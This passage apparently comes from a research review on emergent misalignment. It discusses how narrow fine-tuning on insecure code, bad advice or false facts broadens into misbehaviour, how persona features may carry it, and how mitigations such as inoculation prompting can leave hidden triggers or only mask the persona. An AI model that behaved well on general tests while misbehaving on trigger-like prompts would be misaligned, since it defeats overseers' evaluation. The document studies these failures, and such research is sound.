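A researcher could test this by inventing a set of characters and pretraining two small models on stories about them. Both sets of stories would contain the same amounts of bad medical advice, cruelty and dishonesty, but the same characters would show all three traits in model A's stories, while the traits would be distributed independently in model B's. Both models would then have the same assistant training and the same fine-tuning on bad medical advice. If A became more cruel and dishonest than B, and projecting out A's persona feature during fine-tuning removed the difference, then A's broad misbehaviour would be an inherited bias carried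 by the persona. Without such a result, the first two claims have support, but the third remains a plausible inference.

### A by-product of training

The broad misbehaviour could also arise without any inference about character. Training changes the weights in whatever directions reduce the error on bad advice, and some of those directions may happen to affect other behaviour.

Nadaf tested this by measuring how strongly the first training step raises the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones on unrelated questions. Insecure code raised it more than the same code with an educational purpose did, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two shared. Ordinary chat data raised it more than insecure code did. Most of the early shift towards misaligned answers is therefore unrelated to bad intent.

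The later behaviour fits the persona account even less well. After 375 steps, the models that Nadaf trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. So in this model, the educational control, which first suggested a role for intent, did not lower the rate of misaligned answers.

Another of Nadaf's results gives the persona account some support. If each subject is separate evidence about the same character, the same amount of bad advice should have more effect when it covers more subjects. Nadaf trained one model on bad advice spread over four subjects, and built another by training on each subject separately and adding the four sets of weight changes. The probability of misaligned answers rose about a tenth more in the first model than in the second. However, the comparison reversed when Nadaf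 also took the probability of aligned answers into account. The first model's rate of misaligned answers was also not reliably higher than the average for models trained on a single subject.

Zhang and colleagues also found that, in most of their experiments, a model became more misaligned as its error on the narrow data fell. They varied the learning-rate schedule to look for a model that learned bad financial advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. When they used enough test questions, the largest improvement was only a few points out of 100. A comparison of two datasets can therefore mislead if the model has learned one of them better.

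The two explanations are compatible. In the diagonal linear network, reusing a strong old feature carries a lower penalty than learning a new one, so ordinary training tends to reuse the old one. Similarly, a persona already built in pretraining may be an easy way to fit bad advice. Optimisation would then favour the persona because pretraining had made it easy to use.

### Prior tendencies and disbelief

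Misaligned models misbehave more on some questions than on others. Zhang and colleagues compared these models' harmlessness scores with those of the base models on the same questions and found an average correlation of about 0.3, so the base models' scores account for about 9% of the variation. Activations from the base model or the original assistant, recorded before the narrow training, predicted 20% to 50% of the variation.

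This is some evidence that earlier tendencies persist, but certain questions may invite harmful answers from any model. Zhang and colleagues propose comparing each misaligned model with a base model from a different family. If the correlation between families were just as high, the questions would explain it rather than shared history.

The training data can also conflict with what a model already represents as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60% as the training answers became more obviously wrong. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers but still assigned a higher probability to the true ones in multiple-choice questions.

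They then taught the model a single false fact in two ways. One dataset came from instructions to assert the fact without admitting that it was false, and the other described a world in which it was true. For 11 of 12 facts, the second dataset caused less misalignment, and the model came closer to representing the false fact as true. One could read this as support for the persona account, since asserting what you know to be false is lying, and liars in stories tend to have other faults.

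However, persona vectors did not distinguish the two datasets. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured how strongly each dataset activated eight persona vectors in the original model. Both datasets scored higher than true facts on traits such as dishonesty, by similar amounts. So the scores reflected falsehood but did not predict how much misalignment would follow. The researchers didn't try removing a persona during this training, which would test more directly whether the model uses one.

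### A collapse of the repertoire

Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models play 100 people, such as a tour guide specialised in Himalayan plants, and answer a questionnaire about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o answered 0 or 5 on 19% of questions before fine-tuning and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code. The models also became less consistent when they answered the same question repeatedly as the same person.

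Ordinary fine-tuning explains much of this. After training on secure code, GPT-4o chose an extreme 48% of the time. Averaged over four models, the measure of consistency fell by 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code.

Costa and Vicente also measured how many directions the model uses to distinguish characters. They calculated how the activations for 1,000 characters varied, and from the share s of the variation along each direction obtained the *participation ratio*:

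participation ratio = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

The ratio is 4 if four directions each carry a quarter of the variation, and 1.9 if one carries 70% and the other three 10% each. Shifting all characters equally towards evil would not change it. In the last layer of Qwen3-235B, the ratio fell by 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point, and the researchers trained each version only once.

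They also compared the misaligned models' questionnaire answers with those of the original models playing villains. The villains gave low ratings to care and fairness, while most of the misaligned models, when given no role to play, gave high ratings to nearly everything. This counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply swaps the assistant for a villain. It counts less against the claim of reuse, because a model could reuse an old persona and damage the others in the process, as Costa and Vicente accept.

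### Controlling what training recruits

If narrow training reuses a persona from pretraining, developers could try to prevent this during fine-tuning. In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which projects unwanted directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning. According to Nadaf, it reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold, but developers must first train a misaligned model to find the directions. Nadaf's version avoids this by taking the directions from the original model.

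Whether a model's failure to learn something is a drawback depends on what the developer wants to teach. Someone who has included bad medical advice by accident would be glad if the model failed to learn it. But a company that wants a model to write flawed code for security exercises might find that it no longer can, and a model that can't represent a bad character would be of little use to a novelist. Nadaf found a drawback of this kind with a milder intervention, which kept fine-tuning from changing certain weights associated with the persona. Misalignment fell slightly, but a measure of the model's ability to portray a bad adviser on request also fell, from 9.3 to 3.5. Applying the same restriction to random weights left that ability intact.

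How the intervention works seems to matter a great deal. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a seven-billion-parameter model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%. They explain that the model learned to compensate for the push. Projection removes the component along that direction, so it leaves nothing to compensate for. Penalising the relevant features has also failed, because misalignment came back when training continued for a second pass through the data.

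*Inoculation prompting* instead changes the fine-tuning data. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. A helpful character would also write flawed code if told to, so by Bayes' rule the example is no longer evidence of malice. The educational control works the same way. Nadaf found that such an instruction made the first training step point less towards misaligned answers, while a scrambled instruction of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not train the models further to test whether they ended up better behaved.

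The instruction may also become a trigger. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found inoculated models can behave well on general tests and still misbehave on prompts that resemble the training data. Further training on harmless data, and mixing harmless data into the original set, had the same weakness. This limits what we can conclude from Wang and colleagues' quick repair, since they mostly tested for general misbehaviour.

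Repairs made after training have done no better in Nadaf's experiments. One edit changed the weights so that several layers could no longer write along the persona directions. When Nadaf added the persona to the edited model's activations, misalignment returned at the same strength as in the unedited model. In a new search, Nadaf also found about 97% of the persona back inside the subspace the edit had cleared. To find out whether a repair has removed a persona or only hidden it, a developer would therefore have to test the model with steering and prompts like the training data, as well as with ordinary questions.
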